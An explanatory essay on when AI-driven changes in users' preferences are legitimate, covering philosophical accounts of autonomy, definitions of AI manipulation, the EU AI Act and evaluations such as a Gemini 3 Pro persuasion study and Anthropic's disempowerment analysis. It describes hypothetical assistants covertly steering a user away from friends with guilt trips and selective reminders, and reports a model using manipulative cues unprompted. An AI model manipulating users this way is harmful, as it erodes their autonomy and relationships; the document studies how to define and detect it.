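Her main examples are three people who end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert a friend has taken him to, but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts until he appreciates the music as deeply as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive substances to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a video platform's recommender system, the software that selects what each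 user sees, starts showing Finley jazz videos. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, going to concerts and reading books about it.

Most people will find Daniel's change unproblematic and Elsa's troubling, a difference that the merits of jazz can't explain. Ammann explains it by how much each person determined the process, including whether they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up after any concert. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods exploited her psychology and undermined her ability to change course.

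Ammann concludes that the change in Finley's preferences is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley didn't go looking for jazz, the platform chose videos more for revenue than for Finley's education, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. These factors weaken a person's ability to notice what is happening and change direction, though much less than the cult's methods do. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and presents her account as provisional, to be tested against cases such as parenting and education.

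Daniel's route is an example of what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, in which a person works towards a value they don't yet fully have. The first concert sent Daniel to sleep, so a love of jazz can't be his reason for going to the second. He goes for what Callard calls a proleptic reason, one based on a good he can grasp only partly and indirectly. She argues that such a change can be rational even though the person's old preferences don't support it and the new ones haven't formed. Unlike Paul's would-be vampire, who changes in a single leap, Daniel can check at each concert whether his hunch still seems right.

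This gives the earlier self a better role than the ones considered so far. The earlier self doesn't have to approve the finished preference in advance, and nobody has to predict whether the person will be glad of it. It also allows for new interests, which Howard's comparison of regrets handled poorly. If Ana sensed in the second month that there was more to statistics than the exam, an assistant that helped her follow the hunch would have been supporting a change she was already directing.

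Approval still matters in Ammann's account. Daniel's hunch is a tentative endorsement, and he endorses the change a little more by continuing to go to concerts. But her criterion also depends on what would have happened if he had disapproved. Beth had no opportunity to object. If Elsa had objected, the cult would have worked on her until she stopped. If Daniel had got bored, he would have stayed at home. These differences reflect how much control each of them had, which we can't learn by asking whether they are pleased.

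Some worthwhile changes are unsafe to interrupt, just as someone halfway across a rope bridge may be safer going on than stopping. Ammann sees some force in this objection, and in the idea that an idealised self could authorise such a change. However, she doubts that each person has a single idealised self, or that anyone could know in practice what it would accept. She admits that her criterion will sometimes rule out good outcomes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless the process somehow left each person in control. She accepts this because she thinks that abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

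### How an assistant can prevent a change

An assistant can also fail in the other way Ammann warned about, by preventing a legitimate change, even without pressuring anyone. She explains how by adapting the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. What people value affects what they notice. When they express a value as a metric, such as a grade average or a step count, they pay more attention to what it covers and less to everything else, so they have fewer chances to discover that they care about something it leaves out. A student who watches her grades closely may never find out how much she enjoys a question that won't be on the exam.

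An AI system that optimises for the metric can make this worse. In Ammann's example, a human recruiter might come across an odd job application and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing, whereas an automated system applying fixed criteria would discard it. She also imagines George, who asks his AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the system selects for values he already has, or tries to make him more predictable, he is less likely to encounter anything that would change him.

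George can't redirect his life towards something he never hears about, even though he can ignore the suggestions and so seems to have as much control as Daniel had. An assistant that measured its success only by Ana's marks could have limited her in the same way. It would have given a one-sentence answer to her question about why a famous poll went wrong and returned to the syllabus, and she would have passed the module and taken the subject no further.

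Ammann considers this a harm, not just a missed opportunity. She argues that a society that systematically stopped people from pursuing new values would be authoritarian, because it would deny them a say in who they become. One narrow-minded assistant would fall far short of that, but the argument is more persuasive if millions of people consult similar assistants about their work, reading and friendships.

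### Real options and other people's power

Relational accounts of autonomy consider a person's social position as well as their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists Natalie Stoljar, Paul Benson and Marina Oshana among the writers who require "substantive independence", meaning that other people must not constrain how someone forms their desires and plans. Under this requirement, a woman who freely and rationally chose a life of obedience would not be autonomous while living it.

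On these accounts, the woman's approval of her life isn't enough to make her autonomous, so they depend less on endorsement. But they need another way to determine which constraints matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that they may end up counting people as autonomous only if they live in ways the theorist finds acceptable. Christman doesn't even require autonomous people to be able to give up their deepest commitments. He has a point, since a mother who couldn't bring herself to abandon her child doesn't seem less autonomous for that.

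Another relational idea concerns unused power. *Cardiff University's Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* describes Harriet, who lives in a patriarchal society but whose husband and friends happen to let her explore her ideas. Nobody interferes with her thinking, but a more demanding view of freedom also requires that nobody be in a position to interfere with her arbitrarily.

Ana and Ben are both in something like Harriet's position. The developer could change the assistant's personality at any time without consulting them. Even if it has only ever encouraged their curiosity, they depend on its continuing to do so. Both could object to this dependence, however glad they are of how they have changed, but it doesn't explain why Ben's change is more worrying than Ana's. Ben does have more at stake, because he has arranged more of his life around the assistant.

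Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, combines several of these concerns, arguing that a person needs meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, the ability to refuse or leave, the ability to revise their ends, and some part in governing the systems that structure their choices. She warns that AI systems could make leaving psychologically difficult, or could do what a person asks while gradually narrowing their ability to ask for anything different. We can check some of this without asking Ben how he feels, for example by finding out whether the assistant pleads with him when he says goodnight and whether he still has friends to call. Endorsement is still part of the standard, however, because Ruan contrasts satisfying a preference that a system induced with the value of a commitment that is informed, revisable and "reflectively endorsed".

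### Childhood, surprises and small steps

Children are a difficult case for any account that requires self-determination. A six-year-old doesn't choose to learn to read, can't leave school and doesn't know what novels are like. If legitimacy required her to control the process, almost every upbringing would be illegitimate.

Mele's negative condition avoids this result, because a small child has no long-standing values of her own making for her teachers to overwrite. But it also permits upbringings that it should rule out. In an example by Susan Wolf, which Talbert and Metz discuss, a vicious dictator raises his son JoJo to be just like him. Nobody replaces JoJo's earlier values, and he fully endorses his cruelty.

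Metz suggests a better way to tell the cases apart. Ordinary moral education teaches children that they are agents, that their decisions affect other people, and that they will have to answer for those decisions. A cult may give its members what he calls a "reverse agential education", in which they learn to stop thinking of themselves as qualified to decide. We could therefore judge a child's upbringing partly by whether it leaves her better able to govern how she later changes, including whether she gives up what her parents taught her. This test doesn't require her approval at the time, and it gives a teacher some guidance in advance. We could also ask whether Ana's assistant taught her to check a result herself or to ask it every time.

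Unsought changes are a problem for accounts that stress intention. People fall in love without planning to, or become curious about music they happen to overhear. Ana's love of statistics began in a compulsory module, so at the start she resembles Finley more than Daniel, but this should not count against her. A more sensible rule would let self-determination come after the change, once the person can explore the new interest or drop it. The risk is that it comes too late. By the time Finley is choosing which concerts to attend, the choice may only express an obsession that the videos have already produced. If Finley sometimes watched something else, that would be some evidence against this.

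The ability to stop can also fail to protect a person who changes in small voluntary steps. In one thought experiment, somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more like a murderer. He could do a lot of good with the money, so he accepts. He now minds murder slightly less, which makes the next pill easier to accept. He understands what each pill does and could refuse any of them, yet he may end up a murderer.

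The series of pills seems to pass Ammann's criterion, because Gandhi could have stopped at every step. But each pill weakens the standard he would use to decide when to stop. He could sign a contract in advance that limits him to one pill, but this would take control away from his later self. We could also ask whether the original Gandhi would have agreed to the whole series, but this makes the earlier self's approval the test again. Or we could accept that people can govern their own changes and still end up worse, since a legitimate change needn't be a good one. Even so, whoever sells the pills knows where the series leads, and Gandhi's consent to the fiftieth pill doesn't show that it was acceptable to offer it.

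Ben's steps were also small, and after the first recipe probably nobody could have told him where they would lead. But a developer with records of many earlier users might well be able to see the pattern.

### An exit the person no longer wants

The Heaven's Gate cult, Metz's main example, shows that members' freedom to leave can prove little about whether they changed autonomously. The group let its fringe members come and go. He notes that cults sometimes use this freedom to weed out the less dedicated, which leaves those who remain feeling more committed and under more pressure to stay. In 1994 and 1995, several of the men had themselves castrated to leave their human desires behind. Their leader hadn't demanded it, and they were so eager that they flipped a coin to decide who would go first. A psychiatric evaluation described one member's wish for the operation as authentic and long-standing.

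Metz argues that such members no longer believe they are competent to make decisions and no longer see themselves as separate individuals. They come to want no preferences that differ from the group's. He thinks this explains how the cult harms people who are doing what they want, without our having to show that its beliefs are false. It also explains why leaving isn't enough for recovery, because former members have to relearn that they can decide things for themselves. He finds similar damage in abusive relationships.

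Ben could delete his account in under a minute, but he doesn't want to. He might simply be content and rarely think about leaving. He might be afraid of the first evening alone. Or he might have come to feel that he can't judge a quarrel or write a difficult message until the assistant has told him what to think. He is equally free to leave in all three cases, but his staying is much evidence that the arrangement suits him only in the first.

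So it is more useful to ask what would lead Ben to stop using the assistant, such as carelessness or flattery, than whether he wants to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts that equate autonomy with such competences, including responding to reasons, and don't require people to endorse their own desires. This is probably the most promising way to reduce the role of endorsement, but it has to allow for loyalty. A devoted husband stays with his wife even if she becomes dull company, and that doesn't mean she controls him. Somebody therefore still has to judge which reasons should move Ben.

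### Applying the accounts to Ana and Ben

The accounts differ in how much they depend on what Ana and Ben approve of.

| Account | Where approval matters | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mele's negative condition | In whether the person consented to the manipulation | Nothing disqualifying | Nothing disqualifying, because the change was gradual |
| Christman's non-alienation | In the person's imagined reaction to the history | Probably passes | Uncertain, since attachment could affect his reaction |
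| Ammann's self-determination | In whether disapproval would have changed the course of events | Largely passes once she chose to continue after the exam | Depends on what happened when he tried to change course |
| Freedom from arbitrary power | Hardly anywhere | Fails, because the developer can alter the assistant at will | Fails, with more at stake |
| Ruan's options and exit | In the requirement of a reflectively endorsed commitment | Has options and an exit, but no say over the system | Has a formal exit, but fewer options if his friends have gone |

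Ammann's criterion distinguishes the two users most clearly, and we can apply it without judging whether statistics is more worthwhile than a machine's company. We would look in the record for moments when either of them tried to slow down or turn back. Suppose Ana said in the third month that she was sick of statistics, and the assistant helped her finish the week's exercises and didn't press her to continue. Suppose Ben said one evening in spring that he had been neglecting his friends. The assistant might have helped him write to them, or it might have told him that real friends would understand and asked about his day. The second response would have deflected his attempt to change course, even though he is content now.

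Such moments may be rare. If Ben never expressed a doubt, the record can't show how the assistant would have responded to one. A developer could test this by having simulated users express doubts to the same assistant. That would give evidence about how the assistant responds, but not about whether Ben was ever free enough of its influence to have doubts.

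## Defining and detecting manipulation by AI systems

Suppose Ben told the assistant in February that a friend had forgotten his birthday. From then on, whenever he mentioned a plan for Friday night, the assistant asked whether he had forgiven the friend, and he usually stayed in. The assistant never said anything false, and nobody at the company had told it to bring up the birthday. Several autonomy-based tests reject preferences produced by manipulation, so to apply them we need to know whether the assistant manipulated Ben.

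Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and found that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The paper concentrates on manipulation that no designer intended, which a system could pick up by imitating manipulative people in its training data or by learning what earns good feedback. It also points out that people can manipulate others using only true statements. For example, if I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about real recent crashes.

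### Incentives

Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward during training. If the developer rewards long conversations, the assistant has an incentive to keep Ben at home on Fridays.

A common tool for finding incentives is the causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to connect the system's decisions, the important features of its environment and the reward. Ben's case needs only three points:

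$$a_1 \rightarrow s_2 \rightarrow r_2$$

Here $a_1$ is what the assistant says on Friday afternoon, $s_2$ is Ben's state of mind that evening, including his preferences, and $r_2$ is the reward from the evening's conversation. The assistant has an incentive to control Ben's state of mind because a path runs from its action to its reward through that state. If the developer rewarded each reply separately and ignored everything that followed, this path would no longer create that incentive. More such paths appear when the system has a longer horizon, meaning that its training counts rewards from further in the future. Carroll and colleagues warn that even with short horizons, repeatedly retraining and adjusting a system on short-term measures may push it towards the same long-term strategies.

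A developer can draw this diagram before Ben signs up, and then try to remove the incentive, for example by heavily penalising influence on users. The developer could also train the system on a deliberately inaccurate model in which its messages have no effect on some parts of Ben's mind. But the diagram for Ana looks the same, with her interest in statistics in the middle. Carroll and colleagues give the similar example of a system that orders maths exercises, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe.

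An incentive to influence someone is therefore not enough for manipulation. The system may also never act on the incentive, because it has too little data or ability to learn what works. An incentive isn't strictly necessary either, since a system with random settings could in principle produce a manipulative message by luck. This matters little in practice, and Carroll and colleagues expect much of the manipulation that systems learn to come from incentives. A more serious problem is that someone has to decide what goes in the diagram. Ben's beliefs and preferences may not separate neatly into two points, and the system may not represent him in those terms.

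### Intent

Intent distinguishes a system that reliably acts on an incentive from one that does so by accident. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that the system has a mind like ours or that its designers are less responsible.

Hal Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, has proposed a definition of intent based on criminal law. Under it, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. In Ben's case, three of these conditions are easy to check. The assistant could have asked about his week, it receives his messages if he stays in, and those messages earn reward. Foresight is harder to establish because researchers can't directly read a language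 model's expectations about Ben.

A behavioural test may help detect manipulation. Kenton and colleagues describe agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A researcher could simulate two groups of users who react differently to the assistant's messages. Users in the first group stay home when reminded of an old slight. Users in the second go out to patch things up when reminded, but stay home after a compliment. If the assistant learned through further training to compliment the second group, it would be adapting its messages to keep people at home. If it kept reminding both groups of old slights, it might only be repeating a habit from its training data.

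Leaving intent out of the definition could make it too broad. During training, a system may try out replies almost at random, and one of them might be covert, harmful and well rewarded. Carroll and colleagues think it would be odd to call this manipulation if the system doesn't do it consistently. But including intent makes the definition hard to apply, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it or how much is enough. The philosopher Marcia Baron sets a lower bar even for humans, who need only intend to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Intending to influence someone also isn't enough to make the influence manipulative, since a good teacher plans how each exercise will affect a student. Intent seems most useful for predicting whether an assistant will do the same thing to the next user, since the harm to the current user is the same either way.

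### Covertness

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It matters because people can't consent to influence they don't notice, and may not resist it even if they would want to.

Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires some covertness. They argue that someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows but doesn't agree has been coerced. The claim about coercion seems hasty, because the definition they use requires that a person be left with only one acceptable option. Suppose Ben reaches for his coat and the assistant writes, "I'll just be here on my own, then." He may recognise the guilt trip, resent it and stay anyway, although nothing prevents him from leaving. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening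 the EU AI Act*, use guilt trips as an example of manipulation that the target can recognise, and recommend treating covertness as a good but fallible sign of manipulation.

Covertness isn't sufficient for manipulation either, because almost all software would then count as manipulative. Ana couldn't say why her assistant chose one example over another. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kinds of ignorance count. A person may not know how the system makes decisions, how its developer trained it or even that it is operating. In their paper on the AI Act, Franklin and colleagues favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques that covers influence whose existence, workings or effects people are likely to miss. Ben's Friday reminders meet that definition because he doesn't notice their timing, even though he reads every word.

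Researchers can measure covertness by asking users what they think the system is doing, but users may be wrong, and a question such as "Did the assistant discourage you from going out?" is leading. A less direct method would be to show Ben half of an old conversation and ask him to predict the assistant's next reply. If he can't predict that the assistant will bring up the birthday when he mentions the pub, he hasn't understood the influence. This test also has limits, since the system's designers might fail it too.

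### Harm

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and colleagues on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it:

$$W(\text{without the action}) > W(\text{with the action})$$

$W$ is how well the person's life goes overall. It is hard to measure, as the example of the two possible Bens showed, and for the left-hand side we must also describe a year that never happened.

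One simple baseline is Ben as he was at the start, so any significant change in him counts as harm. Ana's year would then count as harm too, as would the significant changes people go through without anyone manipulating them. An inaction baseline is more plausible. It estimates how Ben's preferences would have developed if the AI system had done nothing, and Carroll and other researchers have tried to approximate this for recommender systems. Farquhar and colleagues instead let the designer choose a "delicate state", the parts of a person, such as moods or beliefs, that the system should have no incentive to change. The designer also specifies how those parts would naturally develop.

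It is still unclear what doing nothing means. For a recommender system, it could mean showing posts at random, showing them in order of date, leaving users to a competitor or having no platform at all. Ben might have had no assistant, a rival company's or one that only answered questions about recipes. If he would otherwise have spent his evenings scrolling through videos alone, the assistant could look harmless or even beneficial. The natural course of events also may not be a good one. Carroll and colleagues admit that these choices conceal value judgments, and ask what we should say if people would have become more politically polarised without the system.

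Honest advice can turn out badly, so harm isn't sufficient for manipulation. Whether harm is necessary depends on what counts as harm. Changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone, and some would call this beneficial manipulation. Others would say that bypassing people's deliberation harms them whatever the result.

Carroll and colleagues suggest avoiding some of these disputes by asking users about their meta-preferences. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This uses the endorsement test to detect manipulation. The approach is attractive because it relies on what users explicitly say they want, but Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that some of those wishes conflict directly with platforms' interests. If Ben said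 in January that he wanted to see his friends every week and in December that he was glad he hadn't, the platform would have a commercial reason to prefer the December answer.

### Rival definitions

Philosophers and computer scientists have combined these elements in different ways. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Franklin and colleagues call this "hidden influence" view the most influential in the field. It explains what is wrong with the Friday reminders if they work because Ben broods at the end of the week and the assistant deliberately exploits that weakness. It doesn't cover the guilt trip that Ben sees through, because that influence isn't hidden.

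Kenton and colleagues' definition covers language agents (AI systems that act through text) and does not require intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, it requires the person's response to benefit the system, as judged by the system's objective, and identifies manipulation by bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or repercussions. The definition is easier to apply to a chatbot and can cover some guilt trips. Its drawback is that it is broad, and Kenton and colleagues concede that it might count a story that plays on the reader's emotions as manipulation.

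Michael Klenk summed up his account of manipulation in the title of a 2022 article, "(Online) manipulation: Sometimes hidden, always careless", cited in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). For Klenk, a manipulator wants to produce an effect and doesn't care whether the method shows the person the reasons they have. This account covers the open guilt trip as well as the hidden reminders, and it doesn't require a plan to deceive. It also suits AI systems, because a reward for return visits doesn't depend on why users return.

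But that is as true of Ana's assistant as of Ben's, so it seems better to look for indifference in how the assistant behaves. A developer could simulate two versions of Ben, one with kind friends and one with cruel friends. If the assistant discouraged both from going out, its advice would not depend on the users' actual reasons. For Ana, the developer could simulate a student who loves statistics and one who would clearly be happier studying history, and see whether the assistant ever helped the second student leave. This test wouldn't require anyone to determine the assistant's intentions or guess what Ben would have done without it.

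### Endorsed manipulation and regretted persuasion

Suppose the developer runs these tests and finds that the assistant discourages users from seeing kind and cruel friends alike, and that it switches to compliments when reminders stop working. Ben doesn't know this. By December he prefers the assistant's company, has thought about why, and is glad. He endorses a preference that manipulation helped to produce. His approval can't change that, because everything that made the influence manipulative happened before he gave it.

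The developer might then show Ben the full record, and he might say that he was better off knowing his friends' faults. This would be some evidence that the manipulation did him little harm, and he is entitled to forgive it. But his later approval wouldn't turn the reminders into persuasion. Carroll and colleagues distinguish persuasion from manipulation by whether the person is aware of the influence and assents to it while it is happening. If Ben had seen the record in spring, he could have told the assistant to stop.

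Ana's case could go the other way. Suppose she asks the assistant whether it is wrong to hold opinions without looking at the data. The assistant says it will argue that this is wrong, gives her the best objections it knows to that view, and recommends a book by someone who disagrees. She reads the book, argues with a colleague for three weeks and is convinced. Two years later, she asks her parents for sources every time they have dinner, and her sister has stopped calling her. She wishes she had never started caring so much about evidence, but she can't stop.

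Her regret is a reason to think that the change was bad for her, but not that the assistant manipulated her, since it hid nothing, exploited no weakness and gave her the means to reject its argument. If the developer treated every regret as proof of manipulation, the safest assistant would be one that avoided any subject important enough for a user to regret changing her mind about it.

The table applies the definitions to these two cases and to the guilt trip.

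| Definition | Friday reminders that Ben endorses | Guilt trip that Ben sees through | Open argument that Ana regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Manipulation, if the system intends it | Not manipulation, because nothing is hidden | Not manipulation |
| Kenton and colleagues | Manipulation, if the reminders bypass his deliberation | Probably manipulation, through pressure | Not manipulation |
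| Klenk | Manipulation, because his friends' conduct makes no difference | Manipulation, if the system is indifferent to his reasons | Not manipulation |
| Incentive, intent and covertness together | Manipulation, if the system acts on the incentive | Doubtful, because little is covert | Not manipulation |

None of these verdicts depends on whether the user is pleased afterwards. Approval and regret can still help developers decide what to examine. If many users became angry on learning about a tactic, developers would have good reason to investigate it. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that a tactic is legitimate, because manipulation can also make people content. User ratings of disempowering chats have the same problem.

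### The disclosure heuristic

Anthropic tells Claude that it is a red flag if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable sharing how it is trying to influence someone, or if it expects the person would be upset to find out. The second sign is the form of process endorsement described earlier. Together, the two signs make up a disclosure heuristic.

Unlike a definition based on covertness, this heuristic also works for the guilt trip. Ben already sees through the remark about being left alone, but it would still be uncomfortable to tell him something like "I wrote that so that you would feel too guilty to leave". The heuristic also needs no baseline or measure of Ben's welfare, and an assistant can apply it during a conversation.

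But the assistant can disclose only what it can recognise. If training has made it tend to mention the birthday on Fridays without reasoning about Ben's plans, it could sincerely say that it was asking about an old hurt. The assistant's earlier influence can also distort the prediction about Ben's reaction, since an attached user may be hard to upset. There will also be false alarms, though these matter less for a warning sign than they would for a definition. For example, a woman might be upset to learn that a friend had rehearsed how to raise the subject of her drinking, even if the friend was kind and truthful.

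Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and good arguments, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. The Friday reminders are accurate, and they are arguably relevant on the night Ben is due to meet the friend they concern. Anthropic's rule against creating false impressions fits the reminders better, because it covers selective emphasis, and a year of hearing only about his friends' failings could leave Ben with a badly distorted picture of them.

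Anthropic's definition of deception does include a form of endorsement. It covers creating false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. This endorsement is hypothetical and applies to the process, regardless of whether the person later likes the result.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. Franklin and colleagues quote its list of prohibited practices, Article 5, in the version that the European Parliament adopted as its position in June 2023. This version would ban AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they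 would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Another clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

The EU's 2024 AI Act kept the harm threshold. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines on the prohibited practices do not bind the courts.

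Because a violation must meet all the conditions, the prohibition is narrower than most of the philosophical definitions. Ben's lawyer would have to show that the reminders impaired his judgment, that he would otherwise have gone out and that losing his friends was a significant harm. Under the 2023 wording, his being glad about the year would not be a defence. The only consent mentioned there is specific informed consent to approved therapeutic uses, which people would have to give beforehand. In practice, though, users who are happy with the outcome are unlikely to take legal action.

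Franklin and colleagues object that the text protects behaviour and overlooks preferences. A system could alter what people want now and affect what they do only much later, when the connection is hard to prove. They would have the Act expressly prohibit systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences. This would describe Ben's year better than a list of forty separate Fridays, none of which did significant harm. It would also require a court to distinguish distorting a preference from changing it. Their account of an informed decision doesn't help much with that, because one of its four parts is the absence of manipulation. (The others are comprehension, accurate information and an understanding of the AI system's influence.)

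Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, has a related worry about time. He accepts that the Act covers significant harm that builds up gradually, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent the harm that can come from months of seemingly insignificant conversations. His main concern is therapeutic chatbots, which could reinforce a user's low mood a little at a time. He also doubts that transparency rules will help, since people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing, as Ben does, that it isn't human, and there is some evidence that labelling a system as AI makes users trust it more.

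### What manipulation evaluations measure

Developers and researchers have begun to test models for manipulation before or soon after release. Many of the tests are benchmarks that examine only what a model writes. Akbulut and colleagues describe several from 2025, including DarkBench, which tests for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and user-retention tactics, and PersuSafety, which tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they can't show whether a manipulative message would change anybody's mind.

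Akbulut and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They think manipulation always involves process harm, because it subverts a person's reasoning, but involves outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they instead told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, in some cases with part of their bonus payment.

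The researchers used another language model, checked against human judgments, to look for eight manipulative cues in the conversations about public policy, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the goal of winning people over to one side. A model can therefore use manipulative tactics without being told to. The 8.8% figure isn't an estimate for everyday use, because ordinary assistants don't usually have a hidden instruction to pursue such a goal.

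| Subject | What participants rated | Main results compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy | Both versions of the model changed opinions more and made people likelier to sign a petition, with no clear difference between the versions |
| Finance | How to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one | Both versions changed allocations more and led more people to invest their bonus; explicit instructions did better only at strengthening existing leanings |
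| Health | Which of two invented supplements they preferred | Explicit instructions reversed more preferences; the version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening them |

More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in the model's favour, and disparaging other people was correlated with more. The model may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting. Results also differed significantly between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should measure manipulative behaviour and its effects separately, in the settings where people will use the model.

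None of this establishes preference change in the strict sense. In the finance task, participants were asked which allocation would make the most profit over five years, a question about beliefs. The health task comes closest, because participants were asked which supplement they preferred. One sleep supplement worked quickly but could leave the user groggy, and the other was slower and gentler. Someone who switched to the first might have started to care more about falling asleep quickly than about a clear head in the morning. They might equally have come to believe that the grogginess was rare, and the scale can't distinguish the two. Each study also took place in a single session, and Carroll and colleagues had warned that manipulation's effects may be too subtle to see over the length of a typical laboratory study. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and mental health among the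 settings that still need testing.

The design comes close to testing endorsement. After the final ratings, every participant watched a video and read an explanation of the experiment, then had to pass a quiz on it. The researchers could ask for the supplement rating again after the quiz. People who returned to their original answer would be rejecting the influence once they knew about it. Those who kept the new answer might have heard a good argument, or might be defending a choice on which they had just spent part of their bonus.

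## What users say later about AI influence

To find out whether people approve of bad influence less often than good influence, researchers need an independent way to tell the two apart. Most studies lack one, so the evidence so far is indirect. It mostly concerns how people rate an assistant that may have misled or flattered them.

### Ratings of conversations that may mislead

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.) They define three ways in which a conversation can disempower someone:

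- Reality distortion makes the person's beliefs less accurate. Ben might come to believe, without evidence, that a colleague is plotting against him.
- Value-judgment distortion moves the person's judgments away from the values they actually hold. Ben might condemn a friend as "toxic" because the assistant did, although he cares more about loyalty than about the friend's faults.
- Action distortion leads the person to act against their values. Ben might send a cold message that the assistant wrote and that he would never have written himself.

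A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of these ratings were within one level of human ratings. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, which they call actualised disempowerment.

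| Distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

(The last column can exceed the middle one because it includes conversations with only moderate potential.) Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Anthropic emphasises in its summary that users mostly asked for this kind of influence, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely resisted the answers.

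The ratings come from a separate sample of about 564,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The percentage was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. It was well below average where users showed signs of actual value-judgment or action distortion, but above average where they had adopted a false belief.

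Anthropic describes the low ratings as a reversal, in which people like these exchanges at the time but rate them poorly once they seem to have acted on them. If people recognise bad influence when they see its results, that is encouraging for the endorsement test. The low ratings are only weak evidence of this, because they follow largely from how the researchers identified the cases. They instructed the rating model to count value-judgment or action distortion as having happened only if the user expressed regret or something close to it, such as resentment. Someone who sent the assistant's message and was pleased with the result didn't count. Users who had complained unsurprisingly gave fewer thumbs-up, and Sharma and colleagues themselves explain the low ratings this way.

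For value judgments, the instructions come close to defining distortion by the endorsement test. They describe a distortion as a shift that the user does not endorse or that conflicts with their authentic values. If the user thinks the new view over and feels that it represents them, the instructions count the change as learning. This is a sensible rule for researchers who can see only a transcript, but it means their data can't show whether endorsement is a good test of value change.

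The researchers would probably not count Ben's case as an actual distortion. They would likely record his preference for the assistant's company as attachment, which they treat as a factor that makes distortion more likely, not as a distortion itself. As long as he is content, the transcripts would contain no regret for the rating model to find.

### Approval from people who believe something false

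Reality distortion provides better evidence, because a belief can be false whether or not the person is glad to hold it. The instructions required the belief to be false or unfounded but did not require regret. In one group of about 50 conversations, users came to believe things such as that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some acted on these beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most users said they still held their beliefs and did not express regret.

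In the rated sample, people who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average. The conversations had damaged the very beliefs these people would use to assess them. A developer who relied on their ratings would count these conversations as successes.

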